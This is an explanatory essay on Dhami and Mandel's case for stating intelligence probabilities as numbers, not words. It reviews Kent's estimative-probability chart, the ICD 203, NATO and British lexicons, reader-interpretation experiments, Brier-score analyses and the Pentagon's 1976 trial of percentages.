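# Words or numbers? Dhami and Mandel on communicating probability in intelligence

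## What did Dhami and Mandel argue, and against what practice?

*Words or numbers?*, by Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel (2021), is a review article in *American Psychologist* about how intelligence agencies should tell governments how probable something is. Most Western agencies do this in words. An analyst who gives an invasion about a 70% chance writes that it is "likely", a term from an official list. Dhami and Mandel argue that agencies should reconsider this practice because the benefits of stating a number outweigh the drawbacks. Dhami is a professor of decision psychology at Middlesex University in London and a former British defense scientist. Mandel is a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government research agency.

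A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "unlikely" (Dhami and Mandel write "linguistic probability"). A numeric probability uses a number instead, either a single value (70%) or a range (60–80%). Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that people can also combine the two. The sender is the person who states the probability, and the receiver is the person who reads or hears it. A standardized lexicon is an official, ordered list of verbal probabilities that assigns each term a numeric range.

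### Kent and the "serious possibility"

The worry about using words to express probability is much older than Dhami and Mandel's article. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The estimate concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, wrote about that phrase in a 1964 essay for the CIA's in-house journal.

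Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he had read the phrase as meaning something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so even the people who had agreed on the sentence understood it differently.

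Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and they ruled that it must never take a modifier. No more "serious", "distinct" or "just" possibilities. For everything else they wanted a chart. Their first attempt began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, and they soon judged the distinctions far too fine for the evidence that analysts work with. The second attempt began with the numbers and had five grades between impossibility and certainty:

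- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

The agencies never adopted Kent's chart. Some colleagues liked it and pinned it to the wall, some laughed, and others opposed it on principle. Kent disparagingly called this last group the "poets". They thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one of them accused Kent of forcing a bogus precision on language. Synonyms also kept appearing, sometimes in revisions by the director of central intelligence, whom no drafter would correct. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and instead nagged people about their wording.

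Two of Kent's remarks bear directly on the later argument. He concedes that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they will miss the exact meaning however carefully the sender fixes it. In a footnote, he adds that the chart would have an analyst call a 30% chance of something important "improbable", but that this word will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends. Terms for the same probability can draw attention to the event happening ("a small chance") or to its not happening ("unlikely"), a property psychologists now call directionality.

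### The rules that followed Iraq

Regulation eventually brought the change that Kent could not get by persuasion. In October 2002 the US agencies produced the estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that preceded the 2003 war. The analysis was wrong, and it did not explain its statements of confidence, according to a National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). That estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. Other countries' agencies wrote policies too, and Dhami and Mandel observe that virtually all of them chose standardized lexicons.

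The American lexicon is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The first version dates from 2007. Its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains this scale:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
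| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must use one of the two sets of terms. The directive strongly discourages mixing them, and a report that mixes them must carry a disclaimer saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. The bands vary greatly in width. "Likely" covers both 56%, little better than a coin toss, and 79%, odds of nearly four to one. Neighboring bands also share endpoints, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely".

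ICD 203 has a separate rule for analytic confidence, which is how well founded an analyst thinks a judgment is. An analyst might put an event at 50% with high confidence after studying years of good data, or with low confidence because there is no evidence either way. Confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the case and the analyst's grasp of the topic. The directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Senior officials had complained that they could not tell confidence from likelihood.

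Likelihood and confidence are harder to separate than the rule suggests. The university paper that ODNI released gives two invented examples. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The paper dates from 2019, four years after the rule, and its authors found the agencies still confused about how and when to use confidence levels. Switching to numbers would not solve this, because a receiver given only "70%" still would not know what the estimate is based on.

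The directive also requires analysts to write as clearly and precisely as possible, and ODNI defines accuracy to include the customer receiving the message the analyst intended to send. These standards turn Kent's ideal into an obligation, but they fit awkwardly with the rule that analysts express a judgment of 79% with a word that also covers 56%.

The scale seems not to have changed since 2015. Later technical amendments dealt with annual training and with the office that hears complaints about biased or politicized analysis. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026, and in July the Federation of American Scientists' index still dated it January 2, 2015. Practitioners still propose alternatives. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, wants "possible" to mean 30–50%, a definition Kent would have opposed.

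America's allies have different lists. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine has five terms: "highly unlikely" (under 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "highly likely" (over 90%). The British "yardstick" has seven terms, with gaps between their ranges. "Likely" means 55–75% and "highly likely" means 80–90%, so an analyst whose estimate is 77% has to round it before choosing a word. The British term for 40% to just under 50% is "realistic possibility", the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent and Foster banned.

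An analyst who puts an event at 85% would call it "very likely" under ICD 203, "highly likely" on the British scale, and only "likely" on NATO's. If the analyst writes "likely" for NATO and an American official reads it by ICD 203, both have followed their own rules, but the official will take the word to mean 55–80%, a range that does not contain the analyst's estimate.

### The argument for numbers

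Dhami and Mandel had already criticized this practice, more mildly. With the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, advised the agencies in 2015 to improve their use of verbal probabilities and to explore numeric ones "wherever feasible". The 2021 article goes further. In outline, Dhami and Mandel reason as follows:

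1. After Iraq, agencies adopted policies for communicating probability, and nearly all of them chose words with ranges attached.
2. The pitfalls of this method are "endemic" to it.
3. Numbers can overcome many of these shortcomings.
4. Numbers have drawbacks too. They are harder to elicit from analysts, and receivers with poor numeracy (skill in understanding and using numbers) may misunderstand them.
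5. Training and practice can reduce those drawbacks.
6. On balance, then, numbers are better, and since intelligence failures are enormously costly, the agencies should reconsider their reliance on words.

The argument depends mostly on the contrast between the second step and the fifth. Words and numbers both have faults, but Dhami and Mandel claim that only the faults of numbers can be fixed.

A later paper, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), gives the fullest reasons for thinking that the faults of words are incurable. A word like "likely" already means something to people before an agency assigns it a range, and they cannot easily suppress their own meaning in favor of the official one. People may also take verbal probabilities as hints about what to do, which is a problem for analysts who are supposed to stay out of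 policy. People also have trouble combining verbal probabilities.

Probabilities expressed in the words of the ICD 203 scale are hard to combine. Suppose an attack requires two independent things to happen, and each is "likely". Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of both, which is about 30% if each is 55% and 64% if each is 80%. The attack could therefore be "unlikely", a "roughly even chance" or "likely", and an analyst couldn't tell which from the words alone. An analyst given 70% for each could multiply them to get 49%.

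Dhami and colleagues also mention that words describe rare events poorly. The lowest band on the American scale runs from 1% to 5%, so the scale has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. This fault looks less inherent in using words than the others, because an agency could add lower bands to its scale. But readers might still attach their own meanings to the new words, which is the more serious problem.

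The claim that training can cure the faults of numbers seems stronger for senders than for receivers. Agencies can train their analysts, and ICD 203 already requires annual training in its standards. An analyst who finds it hard to choose between 65% and 75% can practice and get feedback. But the innumerate receiver may be a minister or a president, whom an agency can't require to take a course. If poor numeracy among customers turns out to be common and harmful, the fifth step is doubtful for the people whose understanding matters most. Dhami and Mandel also need to show why training would rescue numbers and not lexicons, which requires evidence that people can learn to use percentages well but cannot learn an official meaning of "likely".

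Numeric forecasts make feedback easier because they are simple to score. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Another is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 85% scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it does not. "Likely" on NATO's scale covers 60% to 90%, so if the event happens, that forecast could score anything from 0.01 to 0.16, and the scorer has to guess which probability the analyst had in mind.

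Numbers don't help if analysts' judgments are too crude to justify them, as Kent suspected when the 11-phrase chart failed. If analysts cannot tell a 70% event from a 75% one, the extra digit adds no information. Testing whether they can takes a large set of real forecasts with known outcomes. Many in the profession have rejected numbers without waiting for that evidence. Dhami and colleagues, citing the 2021 article, report that the agencies have long been averse to numbers. They attribute this partly to misconceptions about probability and partly to the attitude that analysis is an art and analysts are not mathematicians. Still, the agencies have not avoided numbers entirely. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency ran a trial of percentages in 1976 and discontinued it, but later reports still gave some judgments as percentages or chances out of 10, according to the university paper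 that ODNI released.

The argument from the consequences of failure is that if a misread word can contribute to a war, even a small gain in clarity justifies a good deal of training. Iraq is an imperfect example, because the main fault of the 2002 estimate was that its judgments were wrong, and stating them as "90%" would not have corrected them. Yugoslavia in 1951 is a clearer case of miscommunication, but the invasion never happened. The argument needs evidence of how often receivers misread probabilities expressed in words and how much their decisions suffer, and the same evidence for numbers.

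Dhami and Mandel say their discussion has implications for other fields, though the abstract names only climate science. They had already linked intelligence and climate in earlier work with Ho and colleagues, which compared two questions: how likely Russia's presence in Syria was to trigger a military confrontation with the United States, and how likely rising seas were to force a major evacuation in Indochina within 50 years.

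## How well do readers understand probability words with official ranges?

Readers understand an official probability word fairly well when its range appears beside it. They do much worse when they have to look the range up in a separate table, which is the method agencies mostly use.

### Measuring what a word means

The simplest way to find out what "likely" means to someone is to ask for a single best number. This misses the range of probabilities the person thinks the word covers, so researchers often ask for a lower and an upper bound as well. The fullest method is to build a membership function, which records how well each value from 0 to 100% fits a term. Dhami (2018) describes the procedure in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*. Participants rate how well 0%, 10%, 20% and so on could each replace the word, from "not at all" (0)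 to "absolutely" (1).

Suppose an analyst rates how well "likely" fits each probability, giving 0 for everything up to 40%, 0.3 for 50%, 0.7 for 60%, 1 for 70%, 0.8 for 80%, 0.2 for 90% and 0 for 100%. The peak is the value with the highest rating, 70%. The lowest value that fits at all is 50% and the highest is 90%, so the spread is 40 points. A colleague who accepted only 60% to 80% could have the same peak with half the spread. Both would give 70% as the best number, but they would disagree about whether "likely" can describe an even chance.

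### What the words meant before the official ranges

In 1964, the year of Kent's essay, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Respondents received lists of up to 41 expressions. For each expression, they chose odds from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

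Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. "Almost certainly" did best, with 99% of analysts placing it within 10 points of 90. "Likely" centered on 70 and "unlikely" on 20. "Serious possibility", the phrase that had started Kent's campaign, failed. Fewer than half of the analysts came within 10 points of their most common answer for it, and most answers ranged from 25 to 95.

Wark reports that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts, but the gap in the published figures is modest. The policy officers' most common answer was 80 for "highly likely" and 70 for "probably", compared with 90 and 75 for the analysts. The two groups had the same most common answer for "almost certainly" and "unlikely", and the policy officers had a higher one for "serious possibility".

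These results are fairly encouraging for words, but the standard for consensus was low. Analysts counted as agreeing on "likely" even though 17% of them fell outside a 20-point range. Wark admits that people who disliked putting numbers on words probably didn't return the questionnaire, and colleagues may have discussed their answers. The survey also covers only the words' ordinary meanings, which a standardized lexicon later has to compete with.

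### Giving readers the ranges

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers absorb the ranges in ICD 203, the American scale. Their 924 participants, over half of them Australian, were members of the public who had signed up to hear about a research project. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Two sentences used each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". After each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind.

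Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no ranges, the second could click a link to the full table, the third could hover over a probability term to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total range the two cover. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 percentage points out of 19, so the reader scores 53%.

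Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this measure gives readers lower scores for being more precise than the official range. A reader who takes "likely" (55–80%) to mean 60–75% has understood it correctly, but scores only 60% because their range covers 15 of the official range's 25 points. Mandel and Irwin re-scored the same data by the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. The table below shows the average agreement on both measures, and how often the reader's single best number fell inside the official range in the original analysis.

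| How readers got the range | Original overlap measure | Re-analysis | Best number inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Each overlap score varies by 16 to 21 points depending on the measure used. From the same answers, a critic of the present system could report that readers with access to the table reach 39% agreement, while a defender could report 60%. But on all three measures, showing the ranges in brackets produces much higher agreement than providing the table, which adds only 5 to 9 points compared with giving no ranges.

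The more lenient measure is also flawed, because it can hide disagreement between readers. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 55–60% and another takes it to mean 75–80%, both score 100%, though their estimates are 20 percentage points apart. A high score therefore shows that readers' interpretations comply with the lexicon, but not that readers know how probable the analyst thinks the event is.

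The table helped so little partly because people rarely opened it. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and those people did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among them, agreement on the original measure was only 44%.

Mandel and Irwin also ran an experiment with 1,202 online participants from the United States and Canada. Participants saw the NATO scale and then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an analyst judged the chance that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die). Some participants got only the word "likely" or "unlikely", some got the word with its range, and some got only the range, such as a "60%–90%" chance, a condition that Wintle and colleagues had left out.

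When readers saw only the word, 40% of their best numbers fell inside NATO's range. When they saw the range, 69% did, whether or not the word came with it. On the more lenient measure, overlap was 40% for the word alone, 72% for the word and range together, and 75% for the range alone, and the last two don't differ reliably. Adding the word to the range therefore did not measurably improve agreement. The numbers in the reference table also made little difference. Half of the people in the word-only condition saw a version of the NATO scale without its ranges, and their best numbers matched NATO's ranges about as well as those of people who saw the full scale.

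People who saw only the words interpreted them very poorly, with a median of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only a range. An answer of 50% can mean "I don't know", and Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people cannot turn these words into numbers at all. The scenario may also have pushed answers toward 50%, because every version said that half of the civilians would live or die, and in the word-only version "half" was the only proportion in the sentence. Participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues put "likely" at 73% on average and "unlikely" at 29%, so English speakers do not generally read both words as 50%.

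The 69% is also odd, because participants could see the range while they answered and only had to say what probability the analyst meant. Nearly a third still gave a number outside it. Some of the misunderstanding in these experiments must therefore come from carelessness or confusion about the task, which would occur with any format, so the differences between formats are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

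### Do professionals read the words better?

All of those experiments used members of the public. Intelligence analysts, who work with these words every day, seem to do somewhat better, but the samples are small.

In the first of two experiments in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) asked 481 participants, including 41 analysts, what "likely" and "unlikely" mean in numbers. They asked for the best number and the bounds in separate questions, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the nonexperts gave inconsistent answers to the two questions.

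Both groups also confused probability with analytic confidence. Readers should allow a wider range around an estimate when an analyst reports low confidence, but the confidence terms changed the estimate itself more than the range. ICD 203's rule that probability and confidence go in separate sentences won't help much if readers merge the two anyway. The analysts split about evenly on whether they preferred words or numbers, although most considered numbers more informative.

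Dhami studied how senders choose probability words. 26 British analysts looked at circles that were between 0% and 100% black and described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used 145 different phrases. Half of the analysts used "likely", for anything from 60% to 80%, and slightly more than half used "unlikely", for anything from 10% to 40%. None used "roughly even chance" from the American scale or "realistic possibility" from the British one.

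Other professionals have trouble mainly with the extreme terms. Ho and colleagues had 34 Canadian analysts complete membership functions, and the average peaks for "very likely" and "almost certainly" were 82.9% and 83.5%. The Canadians treated the two terms as synonyms, although ICD 203 separates them at 95%. When Dhami and colleagues tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, the median reading of "highly likely" was 85%, the midpoint of the British range. But the median for "remote chance" was 30%, and the British scale caps it at 5%. The Dutch participants were not native English speakers, as is common in NATO.

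Apart from Wark's 63 policy officers, none of these studies tested the officials who read intelligence reports and act on them.

### Why readers miss the official meaning

Readers take words for very low and very high probabilities to mean something closer to 50% than the official ranges specify. The Canadian analysts' average peak for "remote chance" was 23%, while ICD 203 assigns "remote" 1–5%. The volunteers in the study by Wintle and colleagues showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Part of the shift comes from averaging. Nobody can answer below 0%, so careless answers can only raise the average, and the Canadian answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. The Dutch figure, however, is a median, which a few extreme answers cannot move far. At least for that phrase and that group, the typical reader does mistake a very small risk for a substantial one.

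The official American range for "unlikely" is 20–45%, but people ordinarily take the word to mean something near the bottom of that range. Wintle and colleagues' participants put it at 22% when they saw it outside any sentence, and Wark's analysts most often said 20%. This mismatch may be why "unlikely" had the worst agreement of the four terms on every measure. NATO's range of 10–40% matches ordinary English more closely.

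Context also affects how people interpret probability words. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research in which the severity of an outcome changed how people read the same word. They also cite a study of weather forecasters, who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but still varied as much as other people when the context changed. This supports Dhami and Mandel's view that training can do little to make people interpret these words consistently. Dhami describes another study in which analysts and students gave higher numbers to the same terms when the terms referred to a military operation failing rather than succeeding.

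But context effects don't always appear. Wark's respondents gave a term nearly the same odds in a sentence as on its own. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the forecast was about civilians surviving or dying.

Directionality can change a decision even when readers give two phrases the same probability. In a medical experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, some participants read that there was "some possibility" a treatment would be effective, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility". That phrase makes people think of reasons the treatment might work, while "quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons it might not, so each implies a recommendation. Collins and Mandel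 (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, and that numbers do the reverse.

The official scales have this problem built in. If an American and a British analyst both give a coup a 42% chance, the American must call it "unlikely", which points toward the coup not happening, while the British analyst must call it a "realistic possibility", which points toward it happening. The Dutch participants read "realistic possibility" as 60%, so they took a term that officially means less than an even chance to mean that the event would probably occur. Two allies with the same estimate could therefore push a minister toward opposite decisions about evacuating an embassy.

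### How well do the repairs work?

Brackets have the best evidence. With them, readers' best estimates fall inside the official range 82% of the time, up from 59% with no help. Wintle and colleagues also report an earlier experiment that used sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. Brackets raised overlap there from about 19% to 34%. The lower scores may be partly due to the panel's confusing scale, where "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes "very likely".

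Mandel and Irwin are still wary of brackets, because readers may take the range for the analyst's own estimate. An analyst who thinks the chance of an attack is 75–85% has to choose between "likely (55–80%)" and "very likely (80–95%)". Either way, the reader sees a precise-looking range that doesn't match the analyst's estimate. Mandel and Irwin would rather the analyst drop the word and write "75–85%". They give no data on how often readers make this mistake, but it is easy to make because a percentage after a forecast normally describes the forecast. Brackets also leave the directional word in place.

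A second fix is to base the ranges on what people already mean by the words. Ho and colleagues averaged the Canadian analysts' membership functions and set the boundary between neighboring terms where their curves crossed. On average, 79% of the readings given by 27 British analysts fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale British Defence Intelligence then used. Ranges built only from each person's best-fitting number reached 58%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the full membership functions. When members of the public read the climate sentences, the same method raised the share from about a quarter to a little under half.

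Some of this improvement comes from making the ranges wider, since readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within a wide range. In the climate version, "very likely" became 75–100%, although the panel uses it to mean more than 90%. When Ho and colleagues left out "remote chance" and "almost certainly", the existing American scale did about as well as theirs. The mismatch is therefore mostly at the ends of the scale, and the new ranges resolve it but leave no way to say that something is very improbable. A scale fitted to analysts might also suit their readers less well, because the volunteers tested by Wintle and colleagues read the terms closer to ICD 203 than the Canadian analysts did.

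Dhami and colleagues compared words with line darkness and line thickness as ways to show probability. Their 62 Dutch participants saw three charts in which lines connected 12 people to an insurgent group. A word on each line, or the line's darkness or thickness, showed the probability that the person belonged to the group. The researchers measured how closely participants' estimates rose with the intended probability, with 1 as a perfect score. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, but only the difference between words and thickness was statistically reliable. Participants disagreed with one another about equally in all three formats, and the highest and lowest estimates for a given level were more than 50 points apart on average. When the same item appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

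Visual displays therefore brought no improvement, and their scores overstate how well participants understood them. About a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability, but the scoring did not count this as an error because nobody had told them which way to read the chart. In a real briefing, those readers would get the probability of a threat backwards. A printed key could prevent this mistake, but a key that assigns a percentage range to each shade of gray is another standardized lexicon that readers would have to look up.

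## Do numbers work better, and what do they cost?

Numbers beat words most clearly when someone has to combine several estimates or check them afterward. Most forecasters gain surprisingly little from the extra precision, at least compared with using the bands in ICD 203. Asking officials for numbers can also make them more overconfident.

### What the bands throw away

Suppose an event has probability p and an analyst forecasts q. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. The second term is the penalty for stating q instead of p.

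Suppose a well-calibrated analyst gives a coup a 57% chance and reports it as "likely", which ICD 203 defines as 55–80%. A reader who knows only the band might reasonably assume the midpoint, 67.5%. That adds a penalty of (0.57 − 0.675)², or about 0.011, to the expected score of 0.245 for stating 57%, making the forecast about 4.5% worse. But 57% is close to the worst case. The penalty would be almost zero for an analyst at 67%, and it averages only about 0.005 if estimates are spread evenly across the band.

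Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss on real forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the band it fell in, using four sets of bands, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

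| Bands | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal bands (low, moderate or high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Two equal bands (verbs such as "we judge") | 31% | 562% |

Superforecasters are the project's top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look large in percentage terms partly because their scores were already so good. If an event has a 1% chance and the forecaster has to round up to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, the penalty is only 0.0036, but that is 36% of the expected score. ICD 203 avoids most of this loss by using narrow bands at both ends of the scale.

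For most forecasters, then, the current American scale loses very little. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme answers into equal bands, the median score even improved slightly, presumably because those answers had been too extreme. About three-quarters of the forecasters' answers were multiples of five, so they didn't use much fine detail themselves. The questions had an average of 76 days left to run, so the study can't show how much precision helps in forecasts about the next decade.

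However, this method understates the error that words cause, because it assumes that readers take "likely" to mean the middle of the official band. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with 1,202 people, those who saw the word without a range typically took it to mean about 50%. If the analyst meant 75%, that misreading adds 0.0625 to the expected score, about 12 times the average penalty for rounding within the band. The best reason to give readers a number is therefore to prevent misreading, and finer distinctions are a secondary benefit.

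### Combining several estimates

Intelligence judgments often depend on several uncertain things at once, and multiplying "likely" by "likely" gives no definite answer. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, tested how well people do this kind of arithmetic. In four experiments with 783 participants in total, including intelligence analysts, people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Those who saw single numbers, such as 0.75, were more accurate and more coherent than those who saw words. This was true for both analysts and nonexperts, even after the researchers accounted for calculator use. People who saw single numbers were also more likely to calculate and less likely to guess.

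The fourth experiment also tested ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and people did no better with them than with words. Putting the official range in brackets after the word helps readers understand one judgment, but given this result, it probably won't help them combine several.

People also combine forecasts from two advisers differently when the forecasts are in words. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants and found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but "count" verbal ones, so two matching verbal forecasts tend to lead them to a more extreme one. Teigen and colleagues (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describe a typical result. When two advisers both gave a stock a 60–69% chance of rising, most people gave the same range. When both called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite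 likely" or "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people toward "quite unlikely".

Nobody has fully explained this. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations without finding strong support for any, according to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*. One possible explanation is directionality, since two advisers who say "likely" both point toward the event happening, and the second can seem to reinforce the first.

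Counting isn't always a mistake. If two analysts start from even odds and independent evidence moves each of them to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both read the same report, the answer is still 60%. Friedman and colleagues note that the Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by pooling forecasts, then making the result more extreme. People who average two numbers may therefore be too cautious, and Strueder and Windschitl cite past research in which people combining numeric forecasts often ignored whether the advisers were independent. The problem with words is that people combine them differently from numbers even when the evidence is the same. Letting the wording affect the result is dangerous in intelligence, where two agencies that agree may be relying on the same informant.

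### Keeping score

An agency that records percentages can measure how accurate its analysts are. Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in 2014 with forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. According to Friedman and colleagues, they found the forecasts surprisingly well calibrated. The result matters because the tournament forecasters were volunteers, and skeptics could doubt that working analysts would produce meaningful numbers. In a later review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), Dhami and Mandel point out that numeric forecasts have allowed researchers to measure accuracy in intelligence work and give analysts feedback on it.

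Other national security officials do much worse. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 of them from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, they made over 60,000 assessments, and statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. By the formula above, that error adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score, far more than any loss from rounding to ICD 203's bands. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

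These officials would probably be just as overconfident if they wrote "very likely". But nobody could measure the error as exactly, because the officials could always say they had meant 80%.

### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

American intelligence has already tried numbers. In 1974 and 1975, senior Pentagon officials complained that they could not tell how uncertain intelligence judgments were. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, was among the most persistent, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the episode in the CIA's journal. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in May 1976, wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages when weather forecasters did. Wilson credited the idea for a trial to an earlier director, Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent. Under Graham, the DIA had printed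 Kent's chart inside the cover of its estimates.

The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts added a percentage to their judgments and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the source material. The DIA then surveyed 750 readers of one series, the Defense Intelligence Notices, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and thought the numbers increased their confidence in the DIA's judgments. Hardly anyone liked the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in the series.

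That majority is weak evidence, because only 17% of those surveyed replied, and readers who liked the experiment had more reason to do so. The survey also measured whether readers found the numbers useful, not whether they understood them or made better decisions.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document that settles why it ended but thinks the departure of its backers was among the main reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few others wanted the numbers. A study published in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found them satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that readers understood these words differently. Congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises also took up the agencies' attention.

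Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that percentages "did not always work well". Mathis blamed insufficient training in some cases and the failure to track whether judgments proved accurate. Without that tracking, the DIA took on the drawbacks of numbers but missed one of their main benefits, so its trial is poor evidence that numbers can't work.

The idea of using numbers came back after Iraq. In 2011 a National Research Council report advised the agencies to attach numeric probabilities to their forecasts whenever possible. When Marchio wrote in 2014, ODNI had proposed a version of ICD 203 that would let analysts choose between numbers and words, but the version it issued in January 2015 requires the words.

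### What numbers ask of analysts and readers

People find it easier and more natural to express probability in words, but they prefer to receive numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this the preference paradox. It means that some of the difficulty of getting analysts to use numbers comes from habit, which can change. Marchio quotes a 1975 CIA handbook that reported it was "relatively easy" to shift analysts from words to numbers. In the tournament data, Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and cognitive style had little effect on how precise a forecaster could usefully be. Skill, effort and training in probabilistic reasoning mattered more.

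Overconfidence is a more serious problem. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that stating probabilities as numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. This directly challenges Dhami and Mandel's position, because the numeric format made the judgments themselves worse. Dhami and Mandel would reply that training can reduce the damage. The two-minute result supports them, but it doesn't show whether officials stay better calibrated after months back at work.

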